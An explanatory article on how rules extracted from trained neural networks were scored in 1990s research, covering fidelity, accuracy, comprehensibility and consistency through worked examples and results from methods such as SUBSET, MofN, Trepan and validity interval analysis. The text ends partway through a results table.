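# Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility as criteria for rules extracted from neural networks

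## What were extracted rules, and why did they need scoring?

Rule extraction describes what a trained neural network computes in a readable form, as if-then rules or a decision tree. Researchers took it up at the end of the 1980s because a network could classify cases well but gave its users only a long list of numbers to read. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the subject to Gallant, who built expert systems with a neural network as their knowledge base and wrote a routine that turned a simple network into rules to explain the system's inferences. By the mid-1990s there were many such methods. Their output seldom matched the network exactly, and where it came close it was often too long to read, so anyone choosing between methods needed a way to score the results. Three scores came into general use: fidelity, the share of cases on which the rules give the same output as the network;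 accuracy, the share of unseen cases that the rules classify correctly; and comprehensibility, how well people can read, understand and use the rules.

### A network small enough to read

The networks in question consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each input unit holds the value of one feature of a case, for instance 1 if a patient has chest pain and 0 if not. Every later unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a function that squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, a unit *i* that receives activations *a*ⱼ over weights *w*ᵢⱼ, with bias *θ*ᵢ, computes

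net*ᵢ* = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ + *θ*ᵢ

and then outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−net*ᵢ*)). Training, usually by an algorithm named backpropagation, adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time until the outputs come close to the right labels for a set of example cases. Between the inputs and the output there is usually a layer of hidden units, which let the network draw boundaries more complicated than a straight line.

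Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives an example with no hidden units at all. It has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and one output unit with a bias of −9. The answer is "yes" when the weighted sum plus the bias is greater than zero. Suppose x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. The total is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. A true x3 can only raise it, and x4 has no weight, so the answer is "yes" whatever those two inputs are. That is a rule, and three rules of this sort describe the network completely:

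- if x1 and x2 and x3, then yes
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then yes

Each condition in the "if" part is an antecedent, and every antecedent in these rules is needed. Without "not x5", for example, the middle rule would also cover a case in which x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, where the total is −3 and the network outputs "no".

A more compact form is the M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. "Two of {a, not b, c}" replaces three rules, one for each pair. Craven's three rules likewise reduce to the single rule "if x1 is true and at least two of {x2, x3, not x5} hold, then yes."

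A decision tree presents the same content in the form of a series of tests. A case starts at the root and follows a branch according to the result of each test until it reaches a leaf, which gives its class label. For Craven's network, the root would test x1 and send every case without it straight to "no"; the rest would go on to the two-of-three test. Each path from root to leaf is a rule, so "rule set" can cover both forms for most purposes.

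Extracting rules from real networks is harder. One network in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) had 228 input units and about 3,000 links. Craven points out that *n* yes/no features allow 3ⁿ possible rules, since each feature can appear in a rule as it stands, appear negated, or be left out. Five features allow 243 rules, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Hidden units add another difficulty, because a concept that means something to a doctor or a biologist may correspond to a pattern across many hidden units rather than to a single unit.

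Extraction methods therefore cut the search short or simplify the network before extracting rules, which introduces errors. Towell and Shavlik write that unless the rules copy each unit and its links, there is no limit to the kinds of differences that can arise between the rules and a network of reasonable complexity. The rules may miss cases that the network accepts and accept cases that it rejects. Such errors mostly come from many weak links that the rules leave out but that together change the result.

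### What the description was for

Craven defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". He gave five reasons for wanting a model people can understand.

A readable model lets people validate a system they rely on in a position of trust, such as a diagnostic aid, by seeing how it reaches its decisions. It can also help scientists make discoveries, because a learning system may have found a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Some users may want only an explanation of a single classification rather than the whole model. Craven also expected readable models to suggest better input features, which would make later models more accurate.

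His remaining reason is the refinement of existing theories, which Towell and Shavlik's work illustrates. They took rules from the biological literature for recognising promoters, the short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. Tested on 106 sequences, the rules recognised none of the 53 promoters. Towell and Shavlik built a network from the rules and trained it on examples so that the weights corrected the rules' mistakes. They then had to turn the network back into rules to find out what the corrections were. A trained network without that last step reminded them of Fermat's note about his last theorem, which claims a proof but doesn't give it.

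These purposes do not all require the same kind of rules, and much of the later trouble over scoring comes from this difference. Someone validating a network needs rules that reproduce its mistakes, while a biologist looking for new knowledge about promoters would prefer rules without them.

People who want a readable model can learn rules or a tree directly from the data, so extracting rules from a network is worth the effort only where the network has an advantage to pass on to the extracted rules. Craven argues that networks predict better than the usual rule and tree learners on some problems, and that few if any of those learners can represent what is needed on others, such as sequences in which the answer depends on what came before. To check for such an advantage, nearly every evaluation includes a tree learned directly from the data.

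### SUBSET, MofN, Trepan and C4.5

For each hidden and output unit in a network, SUBSET looks for sets of incoming links whose combined weight is enough to switch the unit on regardless of what the other links carry, and it writes each set as a rule. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of links, so Towell and Shavlik capped the search, but it still produced around 300 rules on each of their two DNA problems. They wrote this version themselves, basing it on earlier methods by Saito and Nakano and by Fu, and called it a "straw man" for their own algorithm to beat, which matters when interpreting its poor scores.

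The MofN algorithm sorts the links into each unit into groups of similar weight, gives every link in a group the average weight, removes groups that make no difference, retrains the biases, and writes what remains as M-of-N rules. In Towell and Shavlik's illustration, a unit has seven incoming links, three with weights averaging 6.1 and four averaging 1.1. The four weak links can never decide whether the unit switches on, so the algorithm removes them, leaving a rule that the unit switches on when at least two of the other three inputs are on. The method depends on weights that fall into clusters, which networks built from existing rules tend to have but ordinary networks need special training to develop.

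Trepan does not look inside the network at all. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use the network as an oracle: the algorithm makes up new cases, obtains the network's answer to each, and grows a decision tree that imitates the answers, with M-of-N tests at its nodes. It expands first the node where there is most fidelity to gain, which it estimates as the fraction of cases that reach the node multiplied by the fraction of those on which tree and network disagree. In their experiments each test rested on at least 1,000 cases, and no tree could have more than 15 internal nodes. (The name also stands for "Trees parroting networks".)

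C4.5, Quinlan's 1993 program, learns decision trees without using a neural network. At each node it picks the single-feature test that most reduces uncertainty about the class, where uncertainty is −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ and *p*ⱼ is the proportion of cases in class *j*. By default it uses a slight variant of this measure. Eight cases split evenly between two classes have an uncertainty of one bit, and a test that separates the classes perfectly reduces it to zero. C4.5 then prunes branches that probably reflect accidents of the training data. It is the usual baseline for extracted rules, and it is fair to expect them to beat it.

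*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the names now used for the two approaches to extracting rules from a network. Decompositional methods, such as SUBSET, build rules from individual units. Pedagogical methods, such as Trepan, learn rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone. The survey also has an eclectic category for methods that combine the two.

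### The criteria

Each of these scores depends on which cases are used to compute it. A model can fit its training cases perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so researchers usually set some cases aside before training, called the held-out test set, and use them only for scoring. When data are scarce, as they were with 106 DNA sequences, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the cases into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. They then report the average of the ten scores. Towell and Shavlik ran this whole procedure ten times to measure accuracy.

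Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou, writing nine years later, called this the prevailing framework in the field and wrote two of the criteria as formulas. Let *X* be the test set and *x* a case in it. Let *f*_R(*x*) be the rule set's answer, *f*_N(*x*) the network's, and *h*(*x*) the correct one. Then

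fidelity = 1 − Prob(*f*_R(*x*) ≠ *f*_N(*x*))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(*f*_R(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*))

Fidelity compares the rules' outputs with the network's, whereas accuracy compares them with the correct labels. A researcher can therefore compute fidelity without labels on any input the network accepts, though the choice of inputs matters a good deal.

Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, define consistency as whether rule sets extracted after different training sessions put the same cases into the same classes. Two sessions on the same data can produce different weights, and if the resulting rule sets disagree, a reader has reason to wonder which one describes the problem and which one reflects an accident of training. Rule sets can be worded quite differently and still be consistent, because the definition covers only their classifications.

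Zhou's measure of comprehensibility is the number of rules and the number of antecedents per rule. These counts describe the size, or syntactic complexity, of a rule set, which is only a proxy for how well a reader understands it. Researchers who used such counts recognized this limitation. Towell and Shavlik called understandability "an ill-defined concept" before plotting rules against antecedents. Craven and Shavlik found the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure" and counted its internal nodes and the symbols in its tests.

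Craven used a different list of criteria: comprehensibility, fidelity, scalability and generality. He considered a method scalable if it still worked on networks with many inputs, units and connections, and if its rule set did not grow merely because the network was larger. He considered it general if it required no special architecture or training. Scalability and generality apply to the extraction method, whereas the 1995 criteria apply to the rules themselves. Duch's teaching notes, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, separate the two, with the four rule-quality criteria under one heading and matters such as computational cost and special training schemes under others.

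Craven measured accuracy in his experiments but left it off his list. This fits his definition of the task as describing the network, which does not require the rules to be correct about the world. Towell and Shavlik wanted rules to be both accurate and faithful to the network. They argued that if extracted rules lose the network's advantage in accuracy, one might as well learn rules directly by some other method, and that if the rules do not capture what is in the network, they are no use for finding out what it learned.

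In 1983 Michalski, a pioneer of learning from examples, proposed a standard that is older and more demanding than any of these lists. His "comprehensibility postulate", which Craven quotes in full, holds that the results of machine learning should be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce", with parts that a reader can grasp as single chunks and put directly into ordinary language. A short rule set could still fail this standard if its conditions don't match the concepts an expert uses. Applying the postulate would require an expert, or at least an expert's own description for comparison, while counting antecedents requires neither.

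### Ten cases scored by hand

Take Craven's five-input network again, and suppose that an extraction method limited to short rules returns these two:

- if x1 and x2, then yes
- if x1 and x3, then yes

Any case that neither rule covers gets the answer "no". The table below applies the network and the rules to ten test cases. The cases and their correct answers are invented. The table leaves out x4, which affects neither the network's answers nor the rules'.

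| Case | x1 | x2 | x3 | x5 | Network | Rules | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
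| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |

The "Network" and "Rules" columns agree on every case except 5 and 6, so fidelity is 8 out of 10, or 80%. In both of those cases x5 is true, and the rules ignore x5.

Accuracy is the share of cases where "Rules" matches "Correct answer". The rules are wrong on cases 4, 6 and 8, so their accuracy is 70%. The network is also 70% accurate, but it is wrong on cases 4, 5 and 8, so the two give different answers on some cases. Case 4 raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, because the rules repeat the network's mistake. Case 5 does the opposite, because the rules differ from the network and are right.

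The rule set has two rules and four antecedents, or two antecedents per rule. Craven's exact description has three rules and nine antecedents. Its fidelity would be 100% on these or any other cases, and its accuracy here would equal the network's own 70%. The five extra antecedents therefore raise fidelity by 20 points but don't improve accuracy. The M-of-N version also has 100% fidelity, and it needs only one rule with four conditions. That is no longer than the flawed two-rule set, but the reader has to count how many conditions hold as well as check each one.

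## How was fidelity measured, and what does the score leave out?

A fidelity score is an average over cases, so it depends on which cases go into it. Zhou's formula, one minus the probability that rules and network disagree, presupposes a distribution of cases. Craven makes this explicit when he borrows a definition from learning theory. For an unknown function *f*, an approximation *h* and a distribution *D* over the possible inputs,

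error(*h*) = Pr_*D*[*f*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)].

In rule extraction, *f* is the trained network and *h* is the rule set. Fidelity is one minus this error, and it is undefined until *D* is specified.

Craven's five-input network shows how much fidelity can vary with the inputs used to measure it, even when the network and the rules stay the same. The network answers "yes" if x1 is true and at least two of {x2, x3, not x5} hold. The flawed two-rule set answers "yes" if x1 and at least one of x2 and x3 are true. They disagree only when x1 and x5 are true and exactly one of x2 and x3 is true. If each feature is true half the time, independently of the others, they disagree in one case out of eight, so fidelity is 87.5%. If x5 is instead true in only one case out of twenty, fidelity rises to 98.75%. If x5 is always true, fidelity falls to 75%.

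### Training cases and held-out cases

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the network's training examples, which had also helped to shape the rules. To decide which groups of links to drop, MofN presents each training example to the network and sets the input from one group at a time to zero. It keeps a group only if this change switches the unit on or off for some example. MofN therefore drops any group that matters only for unseen cases, and a fidelity score computed on the training examples does not reflect the loss.

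Craven instead measured fidelity on held-out test cases, for two reasons. Trepan did not use them during extraction, so the estimate is unbiased, and they follow the problem's real distribution, so each kind of case counts as often as it actually occurs. By 2004, according to Zhou, agreement on test examples was the usual definition of fidelity. The older figures were measured on training cases, so they are not directly comparable with Craven's, which ranged from about 89% to 97% on his six classification tasks.

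Measuring fidelity doesn't require correct labels, so researchers can often find real cases beyond those in the data set. Craven mentions uncharacterised DNA sequences and sensor readings saved from a robot. He meant them for use during extraction, but a researcher could equally well use them to score the finished rules.

### Cases that the extraction method makes up

Trepan queries the network and needs far more cases than most data sets contain. In the thesis, Craven required 10,000 cases at a node before the algorithm could choose a test or a class label there. The heart-disease data covered 303 patients, and each branch leaves fewer of them, so Trepan had to generate nearly all the cases it used.

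One way to invent a case is to draw every feature uniformly from its possible values. Craven considered this reasonable for someone who wants a description that is equally good everywhere in the input space, but he expected that many networks have no short description of that kind. He preferred to concentrate on the regions where real cases are likely to fall, so by default Trepan models how each feature is distributed in the training data and draws new values from that model. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses their observed frequencies. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on each observed value and adds the curves.

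This scheme models the features one at a time, so it captures how often each value occurs but not which values occur together. Applied to hospital records, it could generate a record of a pregnant man. Trepan partly compensates by building new models further down the tree, using the training cases that reach a given node, if a statistical test shows that their distribution has changed.

Craven tested these choices by removing them from Trepan. One variant drew its invented cases uniformly, and another used only the training cases, labelled by the network. He grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes on each of his six tasks and measured fidelity on held-out cases as the trees grew. The table compares each variant with the ordinary algorithm.

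| Task | Uniform invented cases | No invented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | no marked loss | little difference |
| Heart disease | considerably worse | worse |
| Stress in English words | considerably worse | worse |
| Promoters | no marked loss | worse |
| Telephone faults | dramatically worse | better |
| Votes in Congress | no marked loss | little difference |

In the telephone task, Trepan had to describe twenty networks whose combined predictions diagnosed faults in local telephone lines from 23 features. Fidelity on held-out cases was 89.3% with invented cases drawn from the feature-by-feature model, and over 95% without any invented cases. Craven's explanation is that many of the features depend on one another, so the feature-by-feature model produced misleading samples. The tree, which was limited in size, then used its nodes to describe the networks' answers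 to cases that would never occur on a real telephone line. The fresh models lower in the tree were meant to capture such dependencies, but they made almost no difference on any of the six tasks.

Held-out cases revealed this problem. If Craven had scored the trees on more invented cases from the same model, he would have been testing them on the distribution they were grown to fit, and the mismatch with real telephone lines would not have shown. The opposite error is also possible, because even a high score on ordinary inputs reveals little about how a network will behave on unusual ones.

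### A high score from a constant answer

Suppose a network for detecting telephone faults classifies 90% of lines as "good" and the rest as "faulty". The single rule "always good" then has a fidelity of 90%, but it doesn't show how the network distinguishes good lines from faulty ones, which is presumably what the reader wanted to know.

A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise if each judge gave the same proportions of answers as before, but at random:

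κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For "always good", the expected agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Suppose a rule set, like the network, labels 10% of lines "faulty", and that these include half of the lines the network labels faulty. Out of 100 lines, the rules and network agree on 85 good ones and 5 faulty ones. Fidelity is therefore 90%, the same as for the constant answer, so fidelity alone cannot distinguish the two. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

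Towell and Shavlik's tasks were fairly safe from this problem. Half of their promoter examples were promoters. In their data on splice junctions (the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a gene's message), about half the examples were not junctions, and the rest were split evenly between two kinds of junction. A constant answer would have agreed with a good network about half the time. If the rules and the network both used the classes in roughly these proportions, MofN's 93% agreement on splice junctions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.89. The correction matters much more when one class dominates, and a paper that reports only a percentage for such a task should at least state how often the network gives its most common answer.

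### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Towell and Shavlik reported how often the rules matched the network on training examples, both overall and separately for the examples the network got right and those it got wrong. Few later evaluations included this breakdown.

| Task and method | Overall agreement | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
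| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The rules seldom reproduced the network's mistakes. The promoter task has only two classes, so rules that disagree with a wrong network are right. MofN's promoter rules gave the correct answer on about nine in ten examples that the network misclassified. An engineer looking for the network's errors by reading these rules would miss nearly all of them. MofN agreed with the network more often than SUBSET did overall, but it was worse at reproducing the network's errors on both tasks.

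An overall rate must lie between the two rates that make it up. If the network is right on a share *q* of the cases,

overall agreement = *q* × (agreement where right) + (1 − *q*) × (agreement where wrong).

The bottom row of the table breaks this rule, because no weighted average of 0.98 and 0.10 can give 99%, even allowing for rounding. Either one of the figures is a misprint or Towell and Shavlik computed them on different bases. The direction of the result doesn't depend on that row, because the other three show the same gap.

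Solving those three rows for *q* also implies that the networks were right on roughly 95% to 98% of their training examples. This is expected, since training continued until every example was nearly correct, or until it reached a limit on repetitions or stopped making progress. The right-hand column is therefore based on few cases. A promoter network had about 95 training examples and, by this calculation, got about four of them wrong. Towell and Shavlik trained a hundred such networks in their cross-validation, but they drew on the same 106 sequences each time, so the networks may well have misclassified the same difficult sequences repeatedly.

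The calculation also gives a useful baseline. A list of the correct labels agrees with the network exactly as often as the network is right. On the splice-junction training examples, that would be about 97%, which is higher than MofN's 93%, even though the list is made without using the network. When a network is nearly always right on the cases used for scoring, high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the rules describe that network in particular. Cases the network gets wrong are better evidence, and held-out data usually contain more of them.

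### Disagreements that cost little

Fidelity counts every disagreement between the rules and the network equally, whether the network's output strongly favored one answer or barely did. Craven encountered this problem with two networks that other researchers had built without rule extraction in mind.

One of them, by Crites and Barto, controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. At each decision the network estimated a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the current state *s* and each of two actions *a*, stopping at the next floor or continuing past it, and took the action with the better value. The values reflected expected waiting times, with long waits penalised more than proportionally. Craven ran the controller for 30 simulated hours with downward traffic only, recorded 16,623 states and the action taken in each, and gave them to Trepan. The resulting tree had four internal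 nodes. He then scored it on fresh runs under three patterns of traffic:

- 89.4% fidelity with downward traffic only
- 90.8% with traffic in both directions
- 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic as in the mixed pattern

So the tree was slightly more faithful on traffic not used to grow it. Craven then plotted the network's two values against each other for a random sample of test states from the downward traffic. The states in which tree and network disagreed lay close to the line *Q*(stop) = *Q*(continue), where the network's values for both actions were about equal. Where one action had a clearly better value, the tree nearly always chose it too. For such tasks, Craven suggested extracting a tree that can answer stop, continue, or either.

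A score that took this into account would weight each disagreement by the difference between the two values. Two trees that each disagree with the controller in 10 states out of 100 both have 90% fidelity. But if the values differ by 0.01 in each of one tree's ten states and by 0.2 in each of the other's, the average loss per state is 0.001 for the first tree and 0.02 for the second. Even a weighted score would not establish how well a tree could run the elevators itself, because all the states came from runs in which the network was in control, and a tree that made a few different choices would lead the cars into different states.

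The other network, by Weigend and colleagues, predicted the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. To extract a tree, Craven reduced the network's continuous forecast of the next day's change to "up" or "down". The tree agreed with the network on about 80% of 216 held-out trading days, but Craven was disappointed that the nodes after the first hardly improved this figure. He then calculated the profit and loss from trading each day on the tree's predictions and on the network's, with a small charge for every change of direction. The two results stayed close throughout the period.

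His explanation is that the network's forecasts cluster around zero, so a tiny change in the inputs can turn "very slightly up" into "very slightly down". A small tree cannot reproduce all these changes of sign, but it does capture the regions where the network predicts a large move. This is plausible and matches the elevator result, but the profit curves are weaker evidence for it than the plot of *Q* values. Trading profit depends on how far the market moved, not on how far the network expected it to move, and gains and losses on the forty or so days of disagreement could have cancelled out. The test also covered only one network and one period. With 216 days, treated as independent, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way.

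In both examples, the raw score understated how well the tree suited its purpose. It can also overstate this. Rules that agree with a diagnostic network on every routine patient but disagree with it on the few dangerous cases would have high fidelity, and neither kappa nor the percentage would measure how serious those disagreements were.

### Proving a rule instead of sampling

Agreement on a sample, however large, leaves some doubt about the remaining cases. If the rules and the network agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), with no indication of where the disagreements would be. Some early methods accepted a rule on far less evidence. Craven describes one by Saito and Nakano that tested each candidate rule on two inputs and could accept rules that were too general.

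Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* checks rules by proof instead of on a sample. His method, validity interval analysis, works with ranges of values rather than individual cases. To test a rule, it restricts the inputs to the ranges in the "if" part, assumes the network gives the opposite answer, and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the rule holds for every input it covers.

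Craven gives a small proof of this kind for the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes" in his five-input network. Whatever values x3 and x4 take, the total stays between 1 and 5, and a "no" would require zero or less. Without "not x5", the total can fall anywhere between −3 and 5, so assuming a "no" produces no contradiction and the shorter rule fails the test.

Hidden units make the calculation harder. Each unit has a range of possible outputs, and Thrun's method narrows these ranges one layer at a time. It works forward by calculating the smallest and largest totals that a unit can receive from the layer below, and backward by using a unit's allowed range to rule out some values of the units that feed it. Each step uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The ranges never widen, and the method finds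 a contradiction when no set of values fits all of them.

Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table it stood on. To build rules for "safe" and "unsafe" positions, he started from a random position that no existing rule covered and widened the permitted ranges of the angles for as long as the method could still prove the rule. One rule had only two upper limits, 90.5° for the second joint and 27.3° for the third, and covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

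Covering the remaining positions took a great many rules:

| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun writes that an average of 11 rules covered more than half the space, which does not fit these figures. Positions closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe needed more specific rules. Because the boundary is curved, no finite number of rules of this form could cover the whole space.

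These rules have perfect fidelity wherever they apply but give no answer elsewhere. A Trepan tree answers every case, but its answers are not guaranteed to match the network's. Comparing the two therefore takes at least two numbers, coverage and agreement with the network. Coverage also depends on the distribution of inputs used to measure it. Thrun measured it by volume, which counts all joint positions equally, including any that the robot would never use. Later, *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* applied several metrics to a number of rule extractors and found insufficient evidence to call any method superior, though the metrics together showed the strengths and weaknesses of each.

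The proofs also take a lot of computation, because each one requires many runs of linear programming. The method treats layers separately, so it allows for combinations of hidden-unit values that the network can never produce, and it sometimes fails to confirm a correct rule as a result. Craven cited this tendency towards overly specific rules as one reason he designed Trepan around individual cases. Thrun himself wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

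The method's proofs apply only to the network. If the network had learned the arm's movements slightly wrong, a proved rule could still classify a position as safe even though the arm hits the table there.

### Two rule sets with the same score

Different rule sets can have equal fidelity to the same network and still give different answers. For the five-input network, the rules "if x1 and x2, then yes" and "if x1 and x3, then yes" each agree with the network on 87.5% of all possible inputs. They disagree with each other on a quarter of the inputs because the inputs where one rule differs from the network are not the inputs where the other does.

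If two such rule sets have fidelities *F*₁ and *F*₂ on the same cases, they must agree with each other on at least a share *F*₁ + *F*₂ − 1 of those cases. Two rule sets with 95% fidelity agree on at least 90% of cases, whereas two with 80% fidelity might agree on only 60%. Consistency, as Andrews and colleagues used the term, also involves retraining, so the two rule sets may come from different networks. If those networks agree with each other on a share *A* of the cases, the minimum becomes *F*₁ + *F*₂ + *A* − 2. So when fidelity is high, rules are inconsistent mainly because training produced different networks, and a better extraction method would not fix that.

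The best-known experiments of the 1990s did not report consistency. Towell and Shavlik could have calculated it, since their ten rounds of cross-validation produced, for every example, ten rule sets that had not been trained on it, but they compared methods on accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Craven left consistency off his list of criteria. Zhou included it in the framework he discussed, then set it aside to keep the argument simple.

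Consistency received more attention in work on evolutionary methods, which develop rule sets by random variation and selection and so tend to return a different set on each run. Markowska-Kaczmar (2009) devoted a whole paper to it, *Evaluation of rules consistency for genetic rule extraction from neural networks*. Johansson, Konig and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, called the criterion frequently used and overvalued. They extracted rules from groups of neural networks and found that one opaque model could normally yield several different rule sets, all with high and similar accuracy. They saw no reason to consider one of these superior, and they considered it an advantage to have several readable descriptions. They also combined several extracted trees to estimate probabilities, which works only because the trees differ.

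Their definition of consistency is stricter than the one in the 1995 survey because it requires similar rules on every run, not just the same classifications. Differences in wording support Johansson and colleagues' argument that a reader may benefit from several descriptions. Differences in classification, however, matter to anyone who wants to know what the network computes, because if two rule sets from one network give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the network. Running the network on that case shows which one.

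## Were extracted rules more accurate than rules learned directly from the data?

Accuracy became a criterion because rules can also be learned directly from the data, which takes less work than extracting them from a network. Extraction adds no new facts about the world, since the network and the direct learner are trained on the same cases, but it can still produce more accurate rules. As Craven and Shavlik pointed out, an ordinary tree learner runs short of real cases as its tree grows. On the heart-disease data, three even splits leave about 34 training patients at each node. A network, however, can label as many invented cases as the tree needs. If the network predicts better than a directly learned tree would, most of those labels are right and the tree has more good data to learn from. Otherwise, the extra cases mainly reproduce the network's errors in the tree.

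### MofN on two DNA problems

Towell and Shavlik tested their MofN rules on the 106 promoter examples and on 1,000 splice-junction examples, which they drew at random from 3,190 because of limits on processing. They ran ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation and compared MofN with four other ways of getting rules:

- C4.5, which learned trees from the examples alone and turned them into rules
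- LINUS, which gave C4.5 extra inputs recording whether the conclusions of the biologists' rules held for each example (16 extra inputs on the promoter task, added to the original 228)
- EITHER, which edited the biologists' rules directly until they fitted the training examples
- SUBSET, the older extraction method

On promoters, MofN's rules were more accurate than those of the other four methods, with at least 99% confidence, and those four were about equally accurate. MofN's rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly, while SUBSET did much worse. EITHER has no splice-junction result because it could not handle rules containing negation, and its promoter figure comes from its developer's own thesis.

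So on splice junctions the network had no clear advantage to pass on to its rules, and a researcher interested only in accuracy could have just used C4.5. The choice of methods for comparison made a large difference to how this result looked. Towell and Shavlik's earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, compared MofN on splice junctions with only one other rule-learning method, SUBSET, and found MofN more accurate with 99.5% confidence. When C4.5 was added to the comparison, it tied with MofN.

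In the promoter experiments, the networks started from the biologists' rules, whereas C4.5 had no initial rules. But LINUS and EITHER also had those rules and did no better than C4.5, so access to them does not by itself explain the promoter result. Towell and Shavlik suggested that a network can revise a rule in very small steps, while a program that edits rules has to add or delete whole conditions.

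Their other suggestion was that M-of-N rules suit the biology, because a protein can bond to a promoter at several sites and the promoter works if enough of the bonds form. They expected methods based on plain if-then rules to do better on problems that suit those rules. A later result makes it doubtful that the type of rule is the full explanation. Murphy and Pazzani's program ID2-of-3 learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from data. On a larger and more complex set of 468 promoter examples, Craven and Shavlik found it 83.5% accurate, slightly below C4.5's 84.4%. Being able to express M-of-N rules evidently did not help much without a good way of finding the right ones.

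The promoter set is also very small, with only 106 examples, so classifying one more example correctly raises accuracy by almost a percentage point. All ten repetitions drew on the same sequences.

### Trepan on four tasks, then six

Craven and Shavlik used ordinary networks, with no prior rules built in, so their experiments come closer to testing extraction by itself. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on held-out cases, and the last column gives Trepan's fidelity to the networks. All figures except the number of cases are percentages.

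| Task | Cases | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | Trepan | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding regions | 20,000 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

Trepan was less accurate than the network on every task but more accurate than both direct learners. Its advantage over the direct learners was statistically significant at the 5% level on every task except promoters.

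The share of the network's accuracy advantage over C4.5 that Trepan's trees kept varied by task. On heart disease, the network beat C4.5 by 13.5 points and Trepan beat C4.5 by 10.8, so the tree kept 80% of the advantage. Trepan's trees kept a little over half on promoters and votes, and 29% on protein-coding regions. C4.5 already had plenty of real cases to learn from in the protein-coding task, so Trepan gained less from using invented ones.

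Trepan's 10.8-point lead on the heart disease data amounts to about 33 patients, and its 1.6-point lead on the votes data amounts to seven members of Congress.

For his thesis, Craven ran the comparison again with two more tasks, bigger trees and more cases used to choose each of Trepan's tests. He also improved the direct M-of-N learner and called the result ID2-of-3+. Among other changes, it searched more widely for each test and then pruned its trees as C4.5 does. The stress task, from the NETtalk data set, is to predict the stress pattern of English words from their spelling. In the telephone task, "network" means the whole group of twenty.

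| Task | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | Trepan | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Protein-coding regions | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
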